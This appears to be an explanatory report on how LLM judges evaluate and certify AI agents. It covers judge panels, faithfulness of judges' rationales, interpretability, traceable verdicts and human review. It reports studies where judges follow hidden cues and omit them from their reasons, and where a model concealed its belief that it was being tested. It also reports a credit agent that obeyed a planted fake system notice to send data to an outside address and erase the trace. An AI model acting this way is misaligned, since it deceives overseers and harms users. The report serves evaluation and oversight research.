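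Using different models doesn't guarantee that judges' errors will be independent. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. On RAND's edited agent traces, the best panel of three made errors at the same rates as the best single judge. The 14 judges in Jain and colleagues' study were lenient on much the same faulty feedback. However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that majority voting consistently helped judges that check the work of research and coding agents against detailed rubrics, though the gains shrank as votes were added.

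Li's results on two sets of agents suggest that a panel of judges helps when the judges make different errors. On the retail conversations, GPT-6 Sol's estimate of the gap between the agents was wrong by about 27 points, in the opposite direction from the other three judges. Passing a conversation only if at least three of the four judges accepted it cut the error to 0.5 points. On the coding tasks, all three judges were too generous to the stronger agents, and a majority vote had an average error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.8 for a single judge. A tester with a labeled sample can check for shared errors by counting how often the judges are wrong on the same runs.

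### Bias-bounded evaluation

A different approach accepts that the judge is biased and limits how far the bias can move its scores. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, prove a guarantee of this form:

Pr(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

Here D is a batch of outputs, D′ is the same batch after a random edit that should not matter, and M(D) is the list of adjusted scores. The double bars denote the distance between the score lists for D and D′. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, there is at most a 1% chance that such an edit moves the scores by more than half a point.

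To obtain the guarantee, the tester makes many edited versions of the batch and measures Δ, the typical distance the judge's scores move. The tester then shrinks all the scores toward a central value until Δ × √(2/δ) is smaller than τ, and adds random noise. The guarantee comes from the shrinking, because the published theorem sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum.

The scores may have to shrink a lot. At δ = 0.01, √(2/δ) is about 14, so Δ has to be below 0.035. If a judge's scores on a 10-point scale typically move by 0.35, the tester has to compress them more than tenfold, which leaves less than one point between the best and worst possible scores. A tolerance of half a point then covers more than half the remaining scale. Compression can preserve the order of the agents much better than the size of the gaps between them. On a benchmark of 500 chatbot questions, the adjusted scores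 of four judges kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

Feuer and colleagues state that the guarantee does not concern accuracy. A judge that gave every agent the same score would satisfy it. A judge like Im's might also satisfy it if it passed forbidden cancellations however the tester formatted the trace. The guarantee covers an untested bias only if its effect is no larger than that of the edits the tester tried, and a tester who tries only a few edits may underestimate Δ.

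It also applies to only one judge and one batch of outputs, so a change to either requires a new measurement. The same is true of sensitivity and specificity. When a tester replaces the judge, the experts' labels remain valid, and the new judge only has to grade the labeled runs. Changing the agent takes more work, because no expert has seen the new version's runs and someone has to label a fresh sample.

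## Why a judge's stated reasons may not explain its verdict

A developer whose agent has failed a run will want to know what went wrong in that run. Error rates show only how often a judge is wrong, and the judge's rationale may not give the reason either. The rationale usually reads well, refers to events in the trace and leads to the recorded verdict, but it can describe the trace accurately and still omit what decided the verdict.

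### Four kinds of explanation

People use the word "explanation" for at least four things, and each needs a different check.

| Explanation | What it provides | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing rationale | Reasons that a reader accepts | Ask readers |
| Faithful rationale | The factors that determined the verdict | Change a factor and see whether the verdict and the rationale change |
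| Pointer to evidence | The place in the trace where something happened | Open the trace at that place |
| Account of the internal computation | How the model's internal activity produced the verdict | Alter that activity and see whether the verdict changes |

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer $240 with a manager's approval, and the judge fails the run. The judge writes that the agent never told the customer when the money would arrive, and the trace confirms this. But the judge's prompt also contains a line, left over from an earlier test, stating that the agent has failed this scenario before. The tester calls the judge 20 times with the line and 20 times without it. The judge fails the run 18 times with the line and three times without it. When it passes the run, it praises the agent for checking the approval. All the rationales are accurate about the trace, but none of them mentions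 the line, so they don't explain why the judge failed the run so much more often when the line was there.

The missing arrival date may still have contributed to the verdict. Perhaps the line made the judge stricter, and the missing date was the fault it found. The tester can check by adding a date to the agent's message and leaving the line in place. If the judge passes the run, the missing date was a real cause, but the line was another that the rationale omitted. If the judge still fails the run and cites some other flaw, the date made no difference.

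Pointers to evidence are easier to check than a judge's stated reasons. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a user's goal into requirements and follows each one through the trace. The system can mark a requirement as satisfied only if it cites a supporting action or observation. It also records whether the support came from the agent's words or from the environment, such as a tool's output. If the refund agent wrote that it had filed a request, and no tool result confirmed this, a reader could see that the agent's statement was the only support.

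Vineis and colleagues call their explanations faithful, meaning faithful to the trace. An explanation can correctly point to an event in the trace even if that event had no effect on the judge's verdict.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares trace-based explanations of agents with feature attribution, which scores how strongly each input is associated with an outcome. Attribution could show which general behaviors were associated with success across many runs, but it could not reliably identify the rule an agent had broken in a particular run. Checking the trace against a rubric could, but an AI judge did that checking, so its findings need the same scrutiny as any other judge's.

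### Testing whether a rationale is faithful

A researcher can test a rationale by adding or removing a cue in the prompt and checking whether the verdict changes. If the verdict changes but the rationale doesn't mention the cue, the rationale is unfaithful.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) traces this line of research to 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues found that language models followed hidden cues in their prompts and omitted them from their written reasoning. Those models were answering questions, not grading, and much of the later work is also about models in general. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), for example, one cue was a statement that a Stanford professor favored a particular wrong answer. Another model then checked the written reasoning for any reference to a professor. Reasoning that mentioned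 the professor only to dismiss the advice would therefore also count as acknowledging the cue.

The first results for judges came from *The Silent Judge* (2025), which reports that judges favored answers labeled as dating from 2025 over those labeled as dating from 1950, and answers attributed to people over those attributed to AI. The judges' written justifications never mentioned the labels.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran a larger version with six judges. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers added a made-up label to each text, such as a date or a level of education for the author, and then swapped the labels. The table gives some results.

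| Judge | Labels | Texts | Shift in verdicts (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 or 1950 | Answers | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2025 or 1950 | Answers | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 or 1950 | Answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Answers | 3 | 46% |

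The shift is the difference in how often the judge picked the first text under the two arrangements of labels. If a judge picks the first text in 75 of 100 pairs when that text is labeled "2025" and in 45 when it is labeled "1950", the shift is 30 percentage points, and at least 30 verdicts changed.

The last column covers all the rationales, including those for verdicts that did not change. Where the figure is zero, no rationale for a changed verdict mentioned education. For Qwen's verdicts on stories, 13% is 26 of 200 rationales. At least 74 pairs had changed verdicts, so even if each of the 26 came from a different one of those pairs, at least 48 had no mention of education in either rationale. Gemma's 46% is harder to interpret, because the mentions could have come mostly from changed verdicts or mostly from unchanged ones.

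The date can be relevant to a factual question, because an answer from 1950 may be outdated. That might justify the shift in verdicts, but the judge's explanation should then have mentioned it. A better defense of the omission is that the prompt asked for only a brief explanation, which has to leave things out. This defense is less convincing for Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories, where the date changed at least 71 out of 100.

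Judges mentioned the labels in 2% of their rationales for stories and 10% for factual answers, even though the average shift was larger for stories (about 23 points, compared with 18). The criteria for a good story are looser than those for a good factual answer, so a certifier should be especially cautious about rationales for vague criteria such as "professional conduct".

The opposite mismatch occurs too. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen's rationales for factual answers, but the model's verdicts barely changed when the researchers swapped the labels. Someone who read only the rationales might have accused the judge of a racial bias that its verdicts did not show. Tapwal and colleagues also found that some judges' explanations adopted wording that suited a label even when the verdict stayed the same.

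The judges that Marioriyad and colleagues studied are now old, and the evidence on current models is not specific to grading. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) comes from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A judge built on such a model could do more of its grading without leaving a written record.

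Passing a cue test shows only that a judge's stated reasons disclosed the influence of that cue. They might still omit the influence of untested cues.

### Reasons written before the verdict

Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the verdict before the reasons, so the written reasons could not have caused it. Reasons written before the verdict can influence it, but the model may already lean toward a verdict when it starts writing, and produce reasons that lead to that verdict.

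The simplest way to test whether a judge's reasoning influences its verdict is to remove the reasoning. Judges in Feng and colleagues' main experiments explained their reasoning before deciding, but in a further experiment they gave only a verdict. On the easier set of answers, most judges became less consistent. On the harder set, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed about as consistent or improved slightly.

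Reasoning can also make judges more accurate. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that small Qwen 3 models were about ten percentage points more accurate when they reasoned first, using less than twice the computation. According to *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), reasoning helps mainly in tasks such as math and coding, where the judge has to check intermediate steps. It adds little when the better answer is obvious, and it can worsen verdicts when it introduces irrelevant considerations.

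These experiments show that a judge's reasoning as a whole often affects its verdict, but they don't show which parts do. A judge assessing a refund might write one sentence each on the approval, the amount, the greeting and the tone, and only one of those sentences might affect the verdict. To find out which, a researcher has to change one sentence and let the judge continue from there.

Whether changing a sentence in a model's reasoning changes its decision depends partly on how the sentence is changed. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this on models that had to choose whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserting sentences written by the researchers or by another model hardly changed the decision. Having the same model regenerate a sentence until its meaning changed had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped blackmail or whistleblowing completely. The inserted sentences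 often fit badly with the surrounding text, and the model ignored or soon contradicted them. A judge's verdict may therefore depend on its reasoning even if a clumsy edit to that reasoning leaves the verdict unchanged. But some sentences had little effect under either method, including those about the model's own survival, which a reader might have taken for the motive.

That experiment did not involve judges. The closest equivalent that did is Tapwal and colleagues' test of what happens when a judge can't revise its reasons. Five small open models judged pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so there was no reason to prefer either one. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program. The judge first saw the labels swapped, gave a verdict, and then saw the correct labels.

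| Procedure | Verdicts that changed after the correction |
|---|---|
| Give a verdict and a short explanation | 76–85% |
| Consider four named criteria, then give a verdict and explanation | 76–82% |
| Write notes with quotations, lock them, then score from the notes alone | 5–22% |

Once the notes were fixed, the corrected labels had much less effect, which is good evidence that the notes influenced the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues describe the second procedure as reasoning before deciding, but their printed prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation. The improvement over it may therefore come from writing notes first, from locking them, or from both. They also report no confidence intervals, and much larger judges could behave differently.

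A judge's stated reasons can determine its verdict and still be unfaithful, because they can omit something that influenced them. The judges in this experiment could see the labels while they wrote their notes. A label could lead a judge to note more faults in one summary, and the judge could then score the summaries from those notes. The notes would determine the scores but leave out the label's influence. To prevent this, the tester has to keep the label out of the prompt.

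A judge may also write sound reasons and then give a verdict that contradicts them. In Brown and colleagues' study, tool-using judges found the work correct but deferred to an expert's note instead.

### Good reasons with a disputed verdict

Experts can accept a judge's reasons and still reject its score. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had three models grade 12 school science units against a nine-item rubric. For each item, each model gave a score from 0 to 3, its evidence and reasoning, and a suggestion for improvement. Two science education experts then marked whether they agreed with each part. On average, they agreed with 86.1% of the reasons but only 69.6% of the scores.

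Nearly all of that gap comes from one model.

| Judge | Average score given | Experts agree with the score | Experts agree with the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% | 81.6% |

The experts agreed with about 86% of the scores and 88% of the reasons from Gemini and GPT-4o combined. Claude was much stricter, and the experts usually rejected its scores but accepted its reasons. The units all came from programs with a reputation for high quality, so a judge that gave nearly everything full marks, as Gemini did, was likely to agree with the experts on scores.

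For example, in one lesson, students had to design insulation to keep a cup of water warm. Claude gave the lesson a 1 because it did not require students to explain why their designs worked. Gemini gave it a 3 and noted that students analyzed real temperature data and revised their designs. Both observations can be true. The models differed in how much weight they gave each one, and a list of strengths and weaknesses doesn't settle how much each should count. Similarly, a judge could write "the agent obtained approval but did not record a reason" and either pass or fail the agent, unless the rubric specifies how serious the omission is.

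The experts also disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.29 in physical science to about 0.49 in earth science, so some of the rejected scores may have been defensible. The study is also small, with 324 outputs (12 units × nine items × three models). He and colleagues report 648 outputs, but that is the number of expert reviews.

Verdicts can also be right when the reasons are wrong, and the best evidence for this comes from agents' traces. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), judges went through 225 runs by customer-service and coding agents one step at a time. At each step, the judge wrote a critique and then decided whether the agent had made an error. Three experienced data scientists sorted the critiques of flagged steps into three categories: correct, right about the location of the error but wrong or inadequate about the reason,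 and false alarm.

| Judge | Critiques | Right place and reason | Right place, poor reason | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

The judges found a real error in 844 cases and gave a poor reason in 289 of them, about one in three. Poor reasons can mislead developers. Suppose the refund agent pays before the approval arrives, and the judge flags the right step but writes that the amount was wrong. The verdict is correct, but a developer who trusts the stated reason will change how the amount is calculated and leave the real fault in place.

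More reasoning effort raised the same model's share of fully correct critiques from 35% to 58%, mostly by reducing false alarms. Pisupati and colleagues report in their abstract that the strongest judge scored about 88% for location and 65% for reasons. Pooling their published counts across agents and tasks gives slightly lower figures, with no judge above 87% for location or 60% for reasons.

The reviewers looked only at steps that a judge had flagged, so the figures do not measure how many errors the judges missed. Qwen's share of correct critiques is high partly because it flagged fewer steps, and GPT-OSS-120B at high effort found more real errors than Qwen in the coding runs.

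Neither study measured faithfulness. The experts checked whether the reasons fit the lesson or the trace, but did not change anything to test what caused the verdict. A critique they found completely correct could therefore still be unfaithful.

### Looking inside the judge

Researchers could examine a judge's internal activity instead of relying on its written reasons. Xu and colleagues found bias directions inside judges, which shows that internal activity can reveal something about individual scores. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) asked whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict lacks the information it needs or has it but fails to express it.

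One study tested 50 open models as judges on a benchmark in which the more polished answer is deliberately the worse one. Their verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from the judge's internal activity, and it was right 84.6% of the time.

The probe succeeded partly by favoring the shorter answer, which is the better one about 80% of the time on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe was still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a control trained on shuffled labels. The judges' internal activity therefore contained information about the better answer that their verdicts did not reflect.

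This does not explain the verdicts, however. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims:

1. Internal activity contains certain information.
2. Changing the activity changes the verdict.
3. The judge used that information to reach its verdict.

The probe supports the first claim. To support the second, the researchers altered the activity of 41 judges partway through their computation, which changed their verdicts. Explaining a verdict requires the third claim, which the researchers do not say they have established. Similarly, a warning in a company's files shows that the company had the information, but not that the manager read it before making a decision.

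Methods for identifying which parts of a model matter can also be misleading. One common method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.31 with the measured effect of removing components. On two tasks where judges scored single answers against a rubric, the probe had no advantage over the judge's own output. Those tasks are the closest in the study to grading a trace as pass or fail.

Another approach translates a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's method. One copy of a model describes a snapshot of this activity in writing, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together and reward accurate rebuilding, so a description that leaves out too much scores badly.

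The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent description may still contain errors. But in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and did not mention this. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. A judge that relied on a label without saying so would be a similar case, though the audit examined the model's own behavior, not its grading.

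Lindsey reported in a December 2026 update that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and that the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Turning a model's internal activity into text is feasible, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on it, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defense. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

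Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most of the individual neurons in even very large models. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work solid but in some ways overstated. Even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons, explaining a verdict would also require showing how thousands of them together compared a long trace with a long rubric.

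A certifier can't yet replace the judge's rationale with an account of its computation, because most methods for producing one need access to the model's internal activity, which providers of commercial models rarely give to testers. The cue test requires only changing the prompt and calling the judge again.

### Using a rationale as a lead

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful, because a reviewer can check its claims about the trace without knowing what caused the verdict. Suppose a judge writes that the agent paid $240 at step 14 without approval. The reviewer can open step 14 and check the manager's queue for an approval. If there is none, the agent broke the policy, even if the judge actually failed the run because the customer was angry.

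Pisupati and colleagues' results support using rationales this way. About 75% of the judges' flags pointed to a step with a real error, but the judges also gave the right reason in only 49% of flags. Reviewers will therefore get more from the flags by using them to decide where to look than by copying the critiques into a report, provided the judge's argument doesn't sway them.

Checking a judge's rationale against the trace works better for fails than for passes. For a fail, the judge can point to the step where something went wrong. For a pass, it often claims that nothing did, and a reviewer would have to search the whole trace to confirm that. The tester can make passes easier to check by requiring the judge to cite a supporting step for each line of the rubric, much as Vineis and colleagues' system does for each requirement. For the refund agent, the judge would have to cite an approval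 for every payment above $100. The reviewer could check each citation, but would still need the payment records to rule out a payment that the judge had overlooked.

A reviewer cannot detect favoritism by checking the judge's citations one at a time. Suppose two agents omit the arrival date equally often, but the judge fails only one of them for it because the other runs on the judge's own model. Every rationale for a failed run will accurately cite a real omission. The reviewer would find the bias only by also checking the runs that passed, or by giving the judge the same trace under a different agent's name.

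## What people relying on a certificate can check

Most people who rely on a certificate can't check a judge's reasons against the trace because they don't have access to it. They also make different decisions, so they need different information.

| Who relies on the certificate | What they decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Whether to use the agent | Which version, tools and permissions the tester covered, and which kinds of failure remained |
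| Auditor | Whether the evidence supports each requirement | Which trace lies behind each verdict, and what changed before a retest |
| Insurer | What to charge | How often the agent fails and at what cost, plus the evaluator's own error rates |
| Regulator | Whether a company met its legal duties | Who ran the tests, by what method, and who paid |
| Person affected by the agent | Whether to challenge what it did | What happened in their own case, and who can reconsider it |

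In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends keeping one set of evidence and presenting it at different levels of detail to boards, supervisors, auditors and technical staff. It also warns that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has configured the agent properly in its own systems. If a shop raises its refund agent's approval limit from $100 to $500 after the test, the certificate applies to a setup the shop no longer uses. AIUC lists this kind of change as a reason to reassess.

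People affected by an agent's decisions have the least information for judging its certificate. For example, a customer whom the agent wrongly denied a refund did not choose the agent and has no contract with the certifier.

### From the trace to the certificate

Suppose that in one of 200 refund scenarios, a customer claims that a manager has already approved the refund, and the agent pays $240 without checking. The judge correctly fails the run. The table shows what happens to that failure between the judge's verdict and the certificate.

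| Stage | What it records | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The customer's claim, the payment, and no approval | Events outside the agent's tools, such as a phone call from the manager |
| Judge's prompt | The rubric and the trace | Anything the tester cut to save space |
| Stored verdict | Fail | The step, the amount, and how close the judge came to a pass |
| Pass rate | 191 of 200, or 95.5% | Which scenarios failed, and how badly |
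| Test report | The pass rate, the 95% criterion, the repair and the retest | The traces, and perhaps the results from before the repair |
| Certificate | The agent, the standard and the date | The pass rate, the criterion and the failure |

The pass rate leaves out the most important information, which is how the agent failed. Nine unauthorized payments and nine slow replies both produce 95.5%. If an agent makes an unauthorized payment but passes the scenario on a retest after the developer adds a safeguard, its certificate will look just like that of an agent that never made the payment. A buyer might accept the repair but still want to know that the agent once acted on a customer's claim about a manager.

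Announcements to customers can give even less detail. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that the test results proved that ElevenLabs' product is robust. To judge that claim, a buyer would need the number of failures of each kind. Some of this information should exist, because AIUC expects test reports to list findings, repairs and retests.

### Traceable and contestable verdicts

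A verdict is traceable if a reader can find the evidence behind it. It is contestable if someone can get a fresh decision from a decision-maker who examines the run again and is free to reach a different result. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that judges tend to give lower scores when they know of an earlier failure, so asking the same judge to reconsider may not be enough.

A developer may be able to trace a verdict to its evidence but have no way to contest it. Suppose the certifier's archive links the failed refund run to the $240 payment, the relevant line of the rubric and the empty approval queue. The developer replies that the manager approved the payment by phone, which the policy allows, and produces a record of the call. The certifier's software confirms that the links are intact and returns the same fail, and nobody at the certifier has the authority to consider the call record.

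### A record that links evidence to decisions

Bousetouane (2026), in *EIO-Agents*, published in October, proposes an open format for making evaluation decisions traceable. The format separates five things that a single score usually combines:

1. **Evidence** is something the evaluation recorded, such as a tool call or a change to a database.
2. **A predicate** is a defined behavior to test for, such as acting on an untrusted instruction.
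3. **A claim** states that the agent passed or failed on that predicate at a particular point in the run.
4. **Proof status** states whether the evidence is strong enough to establish the claim.
5. **A decision** is PASS, REVIEW or BLOCK.

A claim counts as proven only if ordinary code or an identified person decided it, and only if it cites evidence of something the agent did. A user's message can't prove a failure, because it shows what someone asked for, not how the agent responded. The observed behavior must also match the claim's predicate exactly or, if it is narrower than the predicate, recur in every rerun. Claims decided by a language model never count as proven. They can lead to human review of the agent, but they can't block its release on their own.

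Bousetouane applied the format to tests of three agents, in which a jury of AI judges decided what fixed checks could not. Each finding in the table is a failure on one predicate, as given in the record.

| Agent | Claims | Findings | Findings from the jury | Proven findings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit underwriting | 243 | 12 | 8 | 1 | BLOCK |
| Exam grading | 132 | 12 | 9 | 0 | REVIEW |
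| Healthcare operations | 243 | 34 | 30 | 0 | REVIEW |

The one proven finding came from a message containing a fake system notice, with instructions for the credit agent to send an export to an outside email address and then delete the address from its notes. The agent made the tool call and repeated the behavior in all five reruns. The exam-grading agent also followed a planted instruction and received the same overall score, 49, but it didn't repeat the behavior in five reruns, so its case went to a person.

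None of the jury's 47 findings was proven, but this follows from the rules and is not evidence that the jury was wrong. The jury's citations are more informative. Of its 184 decisions about the credit agent, 43 (23%) rested only on a quotation that the software could not find in the sources for that part of the run, and another six rested only on the user's own message. Any certifier that asks judges to quote the trace could automate the same check.

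A drawback of the strict rule is that some serious failures, such as an invented clinical fact, may be detectable only by judgment. Bousetouane accepts this and leaves such cases to a person.

The software can also rebuild a record from the stored evidence, and it detected the change when Bousetouane edited a decision by hand from BLOCK to PASS. But a successful check doesn't show that the jury would decide the same way again, that a claim treated as proven is true, or even that the run took place. The format can record a person's ruling but doesn't specify who may ask for one, so people may be able to trace a BLOCK decision fully without being able to contest it.

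Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which maintains the format and built the system that tested the three agents. The examples show that the software works on its maker's own data. The paper does not test whether buyers make better decisions with such records.

### Labels that follow their rules and misdescribe the run

A label may describe the evidence behind it poorly, even when a reader can find that evidence. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested this with agents that solved school math problems using a calculator that had a 15% chance of returning a wrong result on each call. The researchers collected up to 1,000 traces from each of eight models and compared what happened in them with labels assigned by fixed rules.

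One rule labeled a run as verified if the agent sent the same calculation to the calculator twice. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 instead, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. The rule correctly recorded no repeated calculation, but a reader who saw only "not verified" would not learn that the agent had overridden a faulty tool.

Depending on the model, such silent corrections followed 10% to 85% of the faults whose effect the researchers could determine. These figures are approximate, because when two people checked a sample without seeing the labels, one agreed with 75% of the flagged corrections and the other with 87%. The rule also wrongly credited agents with checking when they were stuck in a loop, repeating a calculation.

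One researcher reviewed 81 traces and agreed with the verification label on 83% of them, but kappa was only 0.29 because few of the runs contained any verification. The two people who worked without the labels also had a kappa of 0.29 with each other, on 40 randomly chosen traces. The rule is therefore only part of the problem, since people also disagree about what counts as verification.

Whether an agent checks its tools also depends on the task. On the math problems, three models repeated 41% to 70% of the faulty calculations. On chemistry questions, where the numbers were too awkward to work out without a tool, none of the five models tested repeated any. Agents also had to look up chemical data, and they used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 faulty lookups whose effect was clear. A certificate stating that an agent verifies its tools' results could therefore be wrong for the buyer's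 tasks even if it was accurate for the tester's.

Even a simple success rate can mislead. On chemistry questions without planted faults, gpt-oss-20b scored 52% when every run counted and 97% after the researchers excluded runs in which the software serving the model had mishandled its tool calls.

Adeniji and colleagues recommend publishing each label with its evidence, any human corrections, and a note of whether the label's question applied to the run and whether a technical limit cut the run short. They tested their own rules, so their error rates don't carry over to other evaluators, but a certifier could publish the same information with an AI judge's verdicts.

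### Human review

Certifiers can have people check the evaluator's verdicts, and AIUC may already do so. According to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, an article on an Italian technology site, AIUC uses AI to help run and analyze its roughly 5,000 tests and leaves the final check to people. This makes it more likely that AI judges contribute to AIUC-1 certificates, but the account is secondhand. It also leaves unclear whether reviewers see the AI's conclusions before reaching their own.

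That order matters because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too heavily on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured a related effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using an experiment with 410 people. Participants labeled themes in excerpts from community conversations, with five people labeling each excerpt. Some saw labels suggested by an AI model, and others worked without suggestions.

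When people worked alone, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When people saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81–87% of them. Seeing the suggestions didn't make people faster, but they felt more confident. The same GPT-4 answers received an F1 score of 47 out of 100 when graded against the labels from people who worked alone, and 79 when graded against the labels from people who had seen the suggestions.

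The task was subjective and the participants were not experts, so trained auditors might resist suggestions better. If they don't, a judge's measured error rates will be too low. Suppose a judge passes 40 of 100 bad runs. Reviewers who see its verdicts wrongly accept 20 of those passes but label everything else correctly. Their labels show only 80 bad runs, of which the judge passed 20. The judge therefore appears to pass 25% of bad runs, when it actually passes 40%.

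Showing reviewers the AI's evidence without its verdict may be safer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which people checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences with different kinds of help from a fact-checking model. The experiment focused on 280 sentences the model was unsure about. The model judged 60.5% of these correctly, and people working alone did better.

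| What reviewers saw | Reviewers correct when the model was right | Reviewers correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Reviewers who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time when the model was right, but when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people who had no help. These effects roughly canceled out, so the fuller explanation did not clearly improve overall accuracy.

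In a later round, when reviewers had more practice, showing them the evidence alone no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the model's confidence, made them less accurate. A certifier would therefore have to keep testing its reviewers as well as its judges.

Rationales can influence people even on questions they know well. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people gave 3,000 ratings of the plausibility of 200 answers to common-sense questions. Arguments written by AI models shifted the ratings, and some made implausible answers seem more plausible.

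Reviewers can miss an agent's mistakes even when they have the full trace, because traces are long and a process can look reasonable but still contain a mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In one run, the trace listed three items added to a food order, and the participant believed it, although the cart contained only two. In the last study, a clearer display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

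Reviewers also need to know what to look for. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 71 attempts by people overseeing an AI agent on tasks with hidden defects, including one in refund logic. In 23 attempts, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning a supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. Some attempts failed even after a check had produced revealing evidence.

Together these studies support having reviewers write down their own decision before they see the judge's. The sample should include runs the judge passed, since a reviewer who receives only the failed runs can't find a false pass. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, cites an analysis of 284 research papers on long-form text generation. More than half of the papers did not report whether their human reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved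 disagreements. A certificate based on "human-reviewed" results should state whether the reviewers agreed and how disagreements were resolved.

### The dispute over independence

A careful reviewer may still work for an organization that benefits when agents pass. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser also cites Zack Korman's argument that this combination creates conflicts of interest at every step. Outside firms audit the controls, but the developer chooses the firm and AIUC accredits it.

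Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them. That system contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. Kvist similarly told Fortune in 2025 that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk and that insurers can require a company to take certain steps.

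The strength of this answer depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certifier charges $50,000 and that certifying a doubtful agent adds a 5% chance of a $1 million claim. If the certifier pays the whole claim, its expected loss is $50,000, the same as its fee. If it pays a tenth and other insurers pay the rest, its expected loss is $5,000. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that AIUC-1 certification comes with underwriting from Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Other insurers may therefore bear some or all of the losses, which would give them their own reason to examine the tests.

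Insurance also gives only a weak incentive to prevent harm that rarely leads to a claim. Thousands of customers might each lose $20 to a faulty refund agent without any of them suing. But a certifier would lose business if agents it had certified often failed in public, no matter who paid the claims.

In its submission, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and accepts that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could give many institutions false confidence at once. The disclosure helps readers weigh the evidence but doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

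Several proposals would separate these roles:

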